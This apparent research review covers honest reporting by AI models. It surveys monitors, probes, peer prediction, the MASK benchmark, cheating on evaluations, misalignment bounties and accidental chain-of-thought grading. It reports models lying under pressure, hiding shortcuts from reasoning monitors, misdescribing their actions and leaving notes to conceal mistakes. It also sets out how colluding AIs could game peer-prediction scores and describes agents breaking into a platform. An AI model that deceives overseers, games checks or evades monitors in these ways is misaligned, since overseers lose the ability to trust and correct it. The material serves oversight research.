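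The medical and biography tasks are closer to honest reporting because cheating in them means saying false things. Wong and colleagues applied lessons from the coding task by flagging more answers, using easier problems, and either choosing a stronger judge or dropping the answers that the probe flagged. In the medical task, both monitors then reduced agreement with wrong guesses to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge fully suppressed invention, but the probe hardly helped. The probe had caught 68% of the examples it learned from but only about 30% of the inventions the model produced during training.

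A developer can also keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward and use them to oversee the training run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Training then pushes the model less directly to fool the monitor. But a developer who keeps changing a run until the warnings disappear may still end up with a model that evades the monitor.

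### Putting internal activity into words

A probe detects only the property its builders chose. A newer kind of tool describes activations in ordinary language, so an overseer could compare a model's reports with the tool's descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that uses three copies of a model. The first copy is frozen and produces activations as it processes text. The second writes an explanation of one activation. The third receives only that explanation and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the second and third copies for making the reconstruction match the original.

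Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits. An automated investigator using the tool identified the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts, without seeing the data that had caused it. With other tools, the investigator succeeded less than 3% of the time. In a separate test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never wrote this down.

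The explanations are sometimes wrong. They can describe phrases that don't appear in the text, and they may also invent reasoning, which is much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also writes hundreds of tokens, or pieces of words, for each activation, which makes it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.

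In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward explanations for being readable or faithful. They found that the explanations became more informative during training in three Claude models. But the two trained copies of the model could in principle pass information through a private code, much like the reporter that hides messages in its choice of false answers.

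Tools that inspect activations are becoming more important as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. But if a tool that puts activations into words were used to set rewards, a model would lose points whenever the tool invented a thought. The coding experiments suggest that training would also lead the model to tell lies that the tool misses.

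### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Peer prediction scores a report by how much it helps someone predict another source's report, so it doesn't require reading activations. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described the method in 2005 as a way to get honest feedback from people when nobody can check their answers.

Suppose the plant now has two AIs, each with its own sensor. Both sensors are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each AI reports either "alarm" or "silence". An expert, which needs to know only how often these things happen, scores the first AI in three steps:

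1. Before seeing any report, the expert gives the second AI an 18% chance of reporting an alarm, since each sensor gives one on 180 days in a thousand.
2. It reads the first AI's report and updates. After "alarm", a leak has a 50% chance, so the second AI will report an alarm with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. After "silence", that probability is about 11%.
3. It sees the second AI's report. The first AI's score is the logarithm of the new probability of that report divided by the old one.

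If both AIs report an alarm, the first one scores ln(50/18) ≈ 1.02. The full set of scores is:

| First AI's report | Second AI reports "alarm" | Second AI reports "silence" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Alarm" | 1.02 | −0.49 |
| "Silence" | −0.49 | 0.08 |

If the second AI is honest, the first AI expects a score of 0.26 for reporting an alarm and −0.21 for hiding it. If the sensor is silent, the first AI expects 0.02 for reporting that honestly and −0.33 for a false alarm. Honesty has the higher expected score in both cases. The overseer can score the report without anyone opening a pipe, even if the plant stays shut all day, whereas zero-sum scoring of forecasters depends on how the chosen action turned out.

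The score doesn't remove the AI's stake in the decision. If the overseer acts on the first AI's report alone, that AI gains half a unit of output by hiding an alarm, and its expected score falls by only 0.47. The overseer would have to multiply the score by at least 1.07 for the AI to do better by reporting honestly.

### Language models as each other's check

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied this method to language models. Several models answer a question, and each takes a turn as the source, whose answer may help predict the others. A separate expert model estimates the probability of each of the other answers with and without the source's answer. The scheme can also reward the expert with a logarithmic score for its predictions, but the experiments used small expert models and did not train them.

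For the training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then answered questions from a set of about 37,000, and an expert model with 135 million parameters scored the answers. The researchers paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the fine-tuned model on 120,000 of these pairs with DPO. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the process never used the correct answers. Asking a model with seven billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

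Peer prediction was often better at spotting deception when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. When Qiu and colleagues used models as direct judges, the judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. The researchers suggest that a weak expert is helped more by honest answers and harmed more by misleading ones because it relies on them more than a strong expert, which can often work out the answer itself.

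This pattern has exceptions. In comparisons between honest and deceptive copies of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pair of models. At the low end of that range, the deceptive copy scored higher more often than the honest one. The trend still held for answers from different model families, and for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback rather than by following instructions to deceive.

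The scores were also weak predictors of whether individual answers were correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for an expert with half a billion parameters, −0.04 for one with three billion and −0.16 for one with seven billion. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a yes-or-no variable tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the negative ones. Average scores for each subject tracked accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.50 overall and about 0.80 in mathematics. In the humanities the correlation was close to zero, and in general knowledge it was −0.56.

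### Shared errors and coordination

The theory behind the method assumes that all the models and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that, under this assumption, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. They also prove that honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when the models disagree about these probabilities, as long as there are enough models and experts, all from the same varied population. Neither theorem covers models that deceive together.

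Shared errors can distort the scores even without deception. Suppose both of the plant's AIs read the same sensor, and the expert knows this. Each report then predicts the other perfectly, and the average score for honest reports rises from 0.06 a day to 0.47. The overseer therefore rewards the reports more than seven times as much, although they contain less information about the leak.

Now suppose the first AI learns from a pressure gauge that today's alarm is false, but the second AI doesn't. If the first AI reports "silence", the expert becomes certain that the second will too, and the first AI's loss is unlimited when the second reports an alarm. The first AI does better by reporting the alarm, even though it knows the alarm is false. The second AI has in effect become the evaluator, so the first has a reason to simulate it. Longer answers can avoid this, because an AI that reports both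 the alarm and the gauge reading lets the expert predict what a less informed AI will say. Qiu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that a better-informed source can help predict a worse-informed one.

Coordination is a more serious threat. Suppose the AIs have separate sensors again, and both report "silence" every day. If the expert keeps using the old frequencies, each AI scores 0.08 a day, more than the 0.06 it would get for honest reports, and the plant never shuts. An expert that learned from recent reports would already expect silence, so the score would fall to zero. Overseers who use peer prediction therefore need to keep the expert up to date.

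Even an up-to-date expert wouldn't be enough if the AIs shared a cue that the expert couldn't see. Suppose both AIs report an alarm whenever a hidden coin lands heads. The expert initially gives each AI a 50% chance of reporting an alarm, but after reading one report it is certain of the other. Each AI therefore scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 a day for reports that have nothing to do with leaks. Copies of the same model may be more prone to this because they tend to make the same arbitrary choices from the same input. AIs competing under a zero-sum score couldn't both gain by agreeing in this way.

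Qiu and colleagues varied how many of the models were deceptive. With four copies of Llama and an expert of similar size, honest answers scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. On average, a deceptive copy would still have raised its own score by switching to honesty. But the training method pairs high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones, so it would reinforce deception whenever the deceptive answers scored higher. The successful training experiment used three honest copies and one deceptive one.

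Using models from different developers should make their errors less alike, but perhaps not by enough. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% on the first three runs as the model being trained learned to evade it. The accuracy of three judges from other developers, which had no part in the training, fell by 30 to 34% on the same answers. These models were judges rather than peers, but their shared weaknesses suggest that an overseer can't assume models make independent errors just because they come from different developers.

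## Behavioural tests of reporting under incentives, without training

Training experiments show what a reward can teach a model, but an overseer also needs to know how a trained model reports when it has an incentive to mislead. Researchers can test this without changing the model. They put it in a situation where its instructions, a described payoff or a real offer might favour a false report, then compare its report with the information available to it.

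### Recording the belief first

A false statement may be an honest mistake, which makes lies hard to test for. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, dealt with this by recording separately what a model believes and what it states under pressure. Their test has 1,500 examples, and most of them work in three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model a factual question in neutral terms, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They ask it three times, and for yes-or-no questions they add two related ones. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no clear belief.
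2. A separate prompt gives the model a reason to claim something false, for example while it drafts a press statement.
3. Another language model works out which answer the belief and the statement each imply, and a program compares the two. If they differ, the statement counts as a lie.

A model that wrongly believes the rate was below 5%, and sticks to that under pressure, is therefore inaccurate but honest.

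In the 2025 results, Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, so larger models tended to know more but be less honest. The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because larger models gave consistent answers to the neutral questions more often, and the test can detect a lie only when the model has a clear belief.

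Ren and colleagues checked the method in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after it had answered and asked whether the answer was true. Its replies matched the test's labels 83.6% of the time, so the model could often identify its own lies once the pressure was gone.

The pressure in MASK usually comes from whoever writes the prompt. In some examples, the prompt gives the model facts in confidence and pressures it to contradict them when talking to the user. A model that lies in these cases is putting its instructions ahead of honesty, which is bad for the user but doesn't show that it would mislead the person instructing it. The test also leaves out omissions, so an AI that kept quiet about a likely leak would not count as lying.

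### Scores since 2025

By October 2026, the best scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, were about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% with its reasoning mode on, compared with 72.3% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with it off.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because they measure only how often a model doesn't lie. A model that evaded every question would score 100%. According to Scale Labs, models evade the question or lack a clear belief in roughly 25 to 35% of examples. If that holds for a model scoring 96%, it stated what it believed in only 61 to 71% of examples.

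At least one developer has tied release decisions to MASK. According to the essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50% on the rate of lying, and a week later announced Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that this wasn't a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a modified version of MASK and a training penalty for harmful tendencies such as deception, with a language model judging how severe each case is. If the rate of lying falls after such training, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned what a judge overlooks, as happened in the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues.

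### The truth plus a bias

Unlike MASK, a study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues offered language models a payoff for lying, though the payoff was only described in the prompt. The models played Crawford and Sobel's game, in which an AI sees a number ω between 0 and 1, and its payoff is highest when the overseer chooses ω plus a known bias. The prompt stated ω, the bias and the payoff rule. The study collected 39,569 messages from eight models.

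In theory, the AI should reveal only which of a few intervals contains ω, the number it saw. The models instead reported ω plus the bias. For example, a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would typically send "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of ω plus the bias.

The researchers measured how much the messages revealed on a scale where 0 means nothing about ω and 1 means enough to place it in the right twentieth of the range:

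| Bias | Intervals in theory | Information revealed in theory | Information revealed by the models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the theory predicts. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its messages.

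A report can be informative without being honest. A model that sees 0.40 and reports 0.52 isn't stating what it believes, although most of the messages were bare numbers and some may have been meant as recommendations. The exaggeration is so regular that an overseer who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the exact value, but one who takes the number at face value will give the AI exactly its preferred outcome.

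### Why this is a tendency and not an inability

To test whether the models had exaggerated because they couldn't work out the intervals, the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium has. The four reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20 to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with at least 84% at every bias. The other four models almost never did so.

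Without the hint, none of the reasoning models adopted the intervals, even though they usually understood the game. In 41 of 45 checks, they correctly stated which action each side would prefer. So they could produce the strategic answer, at least with help, but didn't tend to use it.

It is less clear how much of this was calculation. In another version, the researchers overstated the number of intervals by two, and no equilibrium can have that many. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a correct interval in 9 to 35% of its messages. GPT-5.5 did so at most 2% of the time and otherwise followed the instruction, using labels such as "Interval 9". It may have worked out the intervals after the correct hint, or reproduced a formula that was probably in its training data.

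The strategic answer would also have left the AI worse off. The overseer in the experiment was a statistical program that learned the average meaning of each message from the collected messages. Such an overseer corrects for a constant exaggeration and chooses ω exactly. With a bias of 0.12, the AI then loses 0.014 on average, compared with 0.050 if it reveals only which of the two intervals contains ω. Giving the models the hint raised their losses in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. Crawford and Sobel's intervals are stable when both sides respond to each other's strategy, but they aren't the best reply to an overseer that can already decode exact numbers.

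The experiment therefore can't show what these models would do if vagueness were rewarded. They also never received a reward, only a description of one, and a model trained on such a reward might behave differently.

A mistake in the analysis nearly hid the result with the hint. The researchers' original program took the first number in each message and treated these numbers as points on one scale, so "Interval 7" became 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" became 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, but the program classed it as able to distinguish only two. The researchers corrected this by reading each type of message separately, then confirmed the result without statistical fitting by searching the text for the right intervals. An overseer who uses software to interpret reports could make a similar mistake and blame the AI for being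 vague.

In a less abstract setting, models were less open about whose interests they served. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight models advised a company. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus was at stake. A bonus tied to something irrelevant had no effect. The models often calculated the bonus in their explanations without identifying it as a conflict of interest. Telling them to disregard the bonus worked better than asking for disclosure or reminding them of the company's other stakeholders.

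### Asking after the model has cheated

A self-report after a real task is closer to what an overseer needs. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, running each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that when the institute asked them about it afterwards, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

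In the other cases, the models often described the forbidden action accurately but presented it as permitted, and the institute doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone. An overseer would probably learn more by asking what the model did than by asking whether it cheated, because the answer to the second question also depends on how the model interprets the rules.

Some newer models misdescribe the actions themselves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt it to cheat, and at first it seemed to do so rarely. An automated grader had flagged some of its solutions, but the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. On closer inspection, the model had claimed to use numbers that differed slightly, but significantly, from the ones in its code.

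In one task, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, a good score on a test like MASK may partly reflect the model recognising the test.

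### A tool for reporting broken tests

An overseer can give a model a way to report the problems that lead it to cheat, instead of questioning it after it has cheated. Coding agents often cheat when faulty tests reject correct solutions. A similar problem, tasks that were impossible as configured, contributed to the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI platform Hugging Face.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested a reporting tool on nine programming problems whose tests had known faults. The agent could use the tool to report a fault to an independent authority. Gomez also tested a written policy that banned editing the tests or hardcoding answers (writing the expected output into the program without computing it). The four conditions were neither measure, the tool alone, the policy alone, and both. Each of eight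 models attempted every problem five times in each condition, making 360 runs per condition. A run counted as cheating if the agent edited the tests or hardcoded answers.

The two Gemini models in the study responded much less than the other six. Separate rates for the two groups follow from the shares of cheating that Gomez reports:

| Condition | All eight models | Two Gemini models | Other six models |
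| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 23.6% | 40% | 18% |
| Tool alone | 15.0% | 33% | 9% |
| Policy alone | 9.7% | 31% | 3% |
| Both | 5.3% | 21% | 0% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. Adding one sentence against cheating to the instructions, without the tool or the policy, lowered the overall cheating rate to 16.9%. Having both measures didn't reduce the share of problems the agents solved, which was 50.6% with neither and 52.5% with both.

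The agents filed 154 reports, and 153 of them named the actual fault. The agent also cheated in only two of those runs. An automated reading of the agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the fault in 38.2% of the runs with the tool, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

Agents often noticed a problem with the tests but left it out of their final answer. Across all conditions, they raised a concern in their reasoning or comments in 44.3% of runs, but in their final answer in only 11.8%, although they were always free to mention it there. In many runs, agents therefore seem to have left the problem out because they had no obvious place to report it, rather than because they were unaware of it or had something to gain from silence.

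This is encouraging for Dearnaley's proposal to pay models for reporting flawed tasks. The agents used the tool for no reward in 16% of runs without the policy and 26% with it, so training would have some reports to reinforce. But Dearnaley's scheme also has to discourage false reports. Although the agents described real faults accurately, the experiment can't show how often they would report faults that don't exist, because every problem on which they had the tool was faulty. Gomez also ran nine sound problems, but only without the tool. Reporting a faulty test is also easier than confessing, because the agent admits nothing about itself.

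Nine problems are too few to show how far the result generalizes, especially since the rate of cheating without either measure ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. The tool's measured effect also includes that of its wording, since the instructions described reporting as "always preferable to gaming the tests". Gomez suggests repeating the experiment with a neutral description. The definition of cheating is also strict. In 70 of the 193 runs counted as cheating, the agent edited a test file but submitted a correct solution. It may have been repairing the test, although it had no permission to.

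Gomez also left out six models that cheated too rarely to show an effect, so the starting rate of 23.6% isn't typical. Rates for newer models depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 4.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, and peralice found about 30%.

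The reports might also become less reliable if agents could gain from them. Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which several agents shared an environment, and misaligned ones filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

### A bounty for revealing misalignment

An overseer may most want to hear about a model's hidden misalignment, meaning aims or tendencies that its developers didn't intend. But the model may expect to lose something by revealing them. In *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered models a share of $100 in real money for reporting their own misalignment. The size of each share depended on how important and convincing the model's evidence was, and each model could say how it wanted its share spent.

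Finlinson and West asked 14 models, five times each, to report misalignment. Only two did, both from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so all five times and Gemini 2.0 Flash once. The reports were mostly about well-known weaknesses, such as making things up or producing biased text on request. In one report, about the bounty itself, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out that it was choosing whatever evidence the judges would find most compelling, and offered this as a mild case of scheming. Finlinson and West accepted all six reports as valid but minor and paid equally for each. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which it had named in three of its five reports. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they ran the test for social bias it had requested, and found a moderate bias.

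In later rounds, fewer models claimed to be misaligned. *Xodarap's Shortform* reports that only Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in July 2025. In December, ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all described themselves as aligned in every run.

These denials are hard to interpret. The models may have been aligned, or misaligned without knowing it. Their training may have taught them to deny being misaligned, or they may not have wanted the money or believed the offer. Finlinson and West's trial runs suggest that the payment mattered little, because models that were told it was only a test and no reward would follow behaved much as they did with the real offer.

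The bounty also differs from a separate honesty reward because it pays nothing for an honest report of being aligned. A model that wanted the money would gain by inventing or inflating a fault, as Gemini 2.5 Pro noted. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same point and said it had nothing to report. The overseer could remove this incentive by also paying for honest denials, but would have to know which denials were honest. A more informative test would make the offer to models in which researchers had planted a hidden aim. A September 2026 post is titled *Model organisms (sometimes) confess their misalignment when offered a deal*, where "model organisms" are models that researchers have made misaligned on purpose.

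### Whether a model should believe the offer

An AI that doubts the overseer's promise needs a larger reward for honesty, just as a penalty must be larger when detection is less likely. If the AI thinks there is a one in ten chance that the overseer will deliver the reward, the reward must be worth more than ten times what the AI would lose by admitting a hidden aim, for example through retraining. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* makes the same point and calls credible commitments a fundamental challenge for such deals. A larger reward doesn't help if the AI has no use for it, and Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* treats it as an open question whether models truly want anything.

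Finlinson and West tried to make their promise believable by paying quickly, using cryptocurrency where possible so that anyone could verify the transaction, and publishing a list of past payments. The prompt linked to that list, but the models could only think or submit an answer, so they could not open it. Even with internet access, a model might not be able to tell whether the page was real.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out good reasons for a model to have such doubts. Researchers routinely lie to models to test them. A model usually can't tell whether a message comes from its developer or from a user pretending to be the developer. No law protects an AI from fraud, and the developer has selected nearly everything the AI has ever seen. Tests like the ones above add to the problem, since many put models in invented situations.

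Forethought, a research organisation, drafted a policy that an AI company could adopt. It centres on a pair of markers called honesty tags, and the company promises never to deliberately deceive a model in any text between them. Only a few designated administrators may use the tags, and software removes them from everything users type. The company logs each use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report every quarter.

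The promise has two exceptions. First, pretraining text may contain the tags next to false statements, because the model should see real discussions of the policy, including criticism. Second, if the company can't filter out the tags and needs a model to withstand any input, it may test that model with false statements inside the tags, but only after training it not to trust the tags.

Outside the tags the policy is narrower, because a ban on all deception of models would rule out a lot of useful research. Models in ordinary use have to know the policy and keep it in mind when somebody offers them a deal. Researchers may still create versions that don't know about it, such as a model that believes another company made it, but they may not make fake offers of cooperation to those versions, apart from a similar exception for stress tests. The policy would rule out offering a fake bounty to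 a model that didn't know about the policy, but would presumably still allow most of a test like MASK.

The company would also state that it intends to compensate AIs for any harm they suffer by helping it, especially if it had deceived them. This wouldn't be a firm commitment, because nobody has worked out what would count as harm. But the company would keep the parameters of every model it deploys, and the prompts from experiments that involved deception, so that it could compensate the AIs later.

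The weak point is that a model learns about the policy from its developer, who could have invented it. Forethought suggests adopting the policy early, so that years of public discussion build up online and enter training data. An advanced model might then tell real discussions from fabricated ones, or might judge that faking so much text wouldn't be worth the effort. Forethought presents this as a rough note after a few days' thought, and the note includes no test of whether any model would believe the tags.

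Such a test would be useful for more than bounties, because several schemes for honest reporting depend on promises that an AI has reason to doubt, such as an overseer's promise to take an unattractive action occasionally or to let a model keep its reward after it confesses. A model can learn to trust the promise about confessions by seeing it kept many times in training. It can't learn in this way to trust a promise that the overseer will have to keep only once, after the model has revealed what it was hiding.

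## What AI companies have observed in their own models

AI companies read many of their models' transcripts from training and everyday use, and some of what they find directly concerns honest reporting. Most of these cases didn't start as tests of honesty, so the models had less reason to suspect that their honesty was being tested. But outsiders depend on the companies for nearly everything they know about these cases.

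### A penalty that reached the reasoning

The most informative case is a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Developers often catch cheating by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and in this run Google accidentally subjected that reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, but Google later analysed it to see what effect such a penalty has.

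According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

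Anyone who judged this run by the reasoning alone would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise measures shortcuts accurately. The figures then imply roughly this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. The vocabulary fell much further, by 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer or milder words. If so, a monitor that searched for particular words would have missed more shortcuts than a monitor that read for meaning.

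In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the words to disappear, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra cheating, because models can learn to cheat more during training whatever the grader sees. The two runs also cover only one setup.

A penalty for cheating can teach a model to leave the cheating out of its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut earns the model 1 unit of reward, and the grader deducts 2 units whenever it detects one. If the grader reads the reasoning, it detects 90% of the shortcuts mentioned there and 30% of the others. A mentioned shortcut is then worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average, and an unmentioned one is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the grader sees only the answer, it detects 30% of both kinds, so both are worth 0.4 and the model gains nothing by leaving shortcuts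 out of its reasoning. It still gains by taking them, so hiding the reasoning from the grader preserves evidence of cheating but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

This is why the task reward has to ignore what a report admits. Google's penalty was for shortcuts, but the model could also avoid it by disclosing less. Confession training is meant to prevent this, but the accident suggests that a developer also has to check which graders have access to the confession, since a grader can penalise admissions without being instructed to.

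### How reasoning differs from a report

Applying this lesson to reports requires some care, because a model writes its reasoning to work out an answer, not to inform the overseer who reads it. A report's only use is to inform its reader, so a model can change what it writes there without doing any worse at the task.

Models also have less control over their reasoning than over their final output. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes more than 14,000 test tasks with instructions about the reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 36.1% across models and was below 10% for most of them. When similar instructions applied to the final output, the same models complied between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used the word and then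 used it four more times.

If a penalty can remove admissions from text that models control this poorly, it can probably remove them from a report more easily. But following an instruction is different from changing under training. Training could have made silent shortcuts more likely in Google's run without the model deciding to hide anything.

Models from different developers also differ in how much they can control their own reasoning. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, concludes from Google's safety results that the newer Argon can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive, but does worse on hard tasks when it tries to do so. An overseer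 can therefore trust the reasoning most on tasks that the model can't solve without it.

Even without a penalty, a model's reasoning can leave out a great deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers added hints to test questions. When the hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring disclosed doing so in fewer than 2% of cases, whereas the model in Google's run initially mentioned 89% of its shortcuts. The starting level of disclosure seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

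A model's reasoning and its reports probably need different treatment. A developer can leave reasoning unrewarded and still learn from it, because the task gives the model a reason to write it. The task gives the model no such reason to write a report, so reports need a separate reward for honesty. Rewarding the reasoning for honesty too might turn it into another report, written to satisfy a reader.

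### The same accident at OpenAI and Anthropic

In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google says it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, which would put this pressure on its models. It does use the monitors' findings to fix faulty training tasks, as a developer could also do with confessions. This may still put some indirect pressure on the reasoning, but much less than a penalty would.

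OpenAI has also graded reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks during training. The review describes a kind of damage that OpenAI's general measure of how well monitors can read the reasoning might miss. Suppose a model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of its attempts. Only about 15 attempts in a million would both mention the goal and go to the affected grader (the review gives ten times that number, apparently because of a multiplication error). If training taught the model to leave out those mentions and changed nothing else, the general measure would stay the same.

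So few examples might not be enough to teach this. OpenAI staff told the reviewer they thought it unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. The reviewer accepts that the staff may have read enough transcripts to rule it out. The example does show that a developer checking for lost admissions has to look at the rare cases where the model had something to admit, rather than at an average over all the reasoning.

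Anthropic's record is similar. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the exposure of reasoning to grading pressure among the topics of the company's August 2026 report. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also criticises training that selects against whatever cheating a developer happens to observe. Such training might leave the tendency to cheat in place and favour forms of cheating that are harder to see. Given the accidents at three leading developers, it would be unwise to assume that a reporting channel is separate just because its designers intended it to be.

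### Invented sources and notes about hiding mistakes

OpenAI's September 2026 disclosures include failures in what models tell their users. They describe a model presenting fabricated figures as sourced, a model making up a citation, and a model writing notes that told its later self to hide mistakes.

An overseer can often check a figure or citation against its source, so spot checks with a penalty for false ones should work fairly well. It's harder to know whether the model lied, because it may produce a plausible reference without recognising that it made it up. A log of which pages the model opened would help, since a model that never opened a source has at least some reason to know that it didn't take a figure from there.

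The notes are stronger evidence of dishonesty, because a model can't leave an instruction to hide a mistake unless it has in some sense registered the mistake. They also show a limit of rewarding only the final report. A long task may span many sessions, with notes as the model's only memory of the earlier ones. When the overseer asks for a report, the model that writes it has already read an instruction to conceal something.

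After training by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nearly always admitted to a secret objective. The same training might also lead a model to disregard such a note, but those secrets came from someone else's instructions, and nobody seems to have tested whether the result holds when a model instructs itself. A simpler precaution is for the overseer to read the notes, preferably without penalising the model for what they contain.

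### Hard tasks without a safe exit

A model may also misbehave because an honest report of failure earns it nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies this as one cause of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity evaluation. Each of the evaluation's 898 tasks required an agent to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident.

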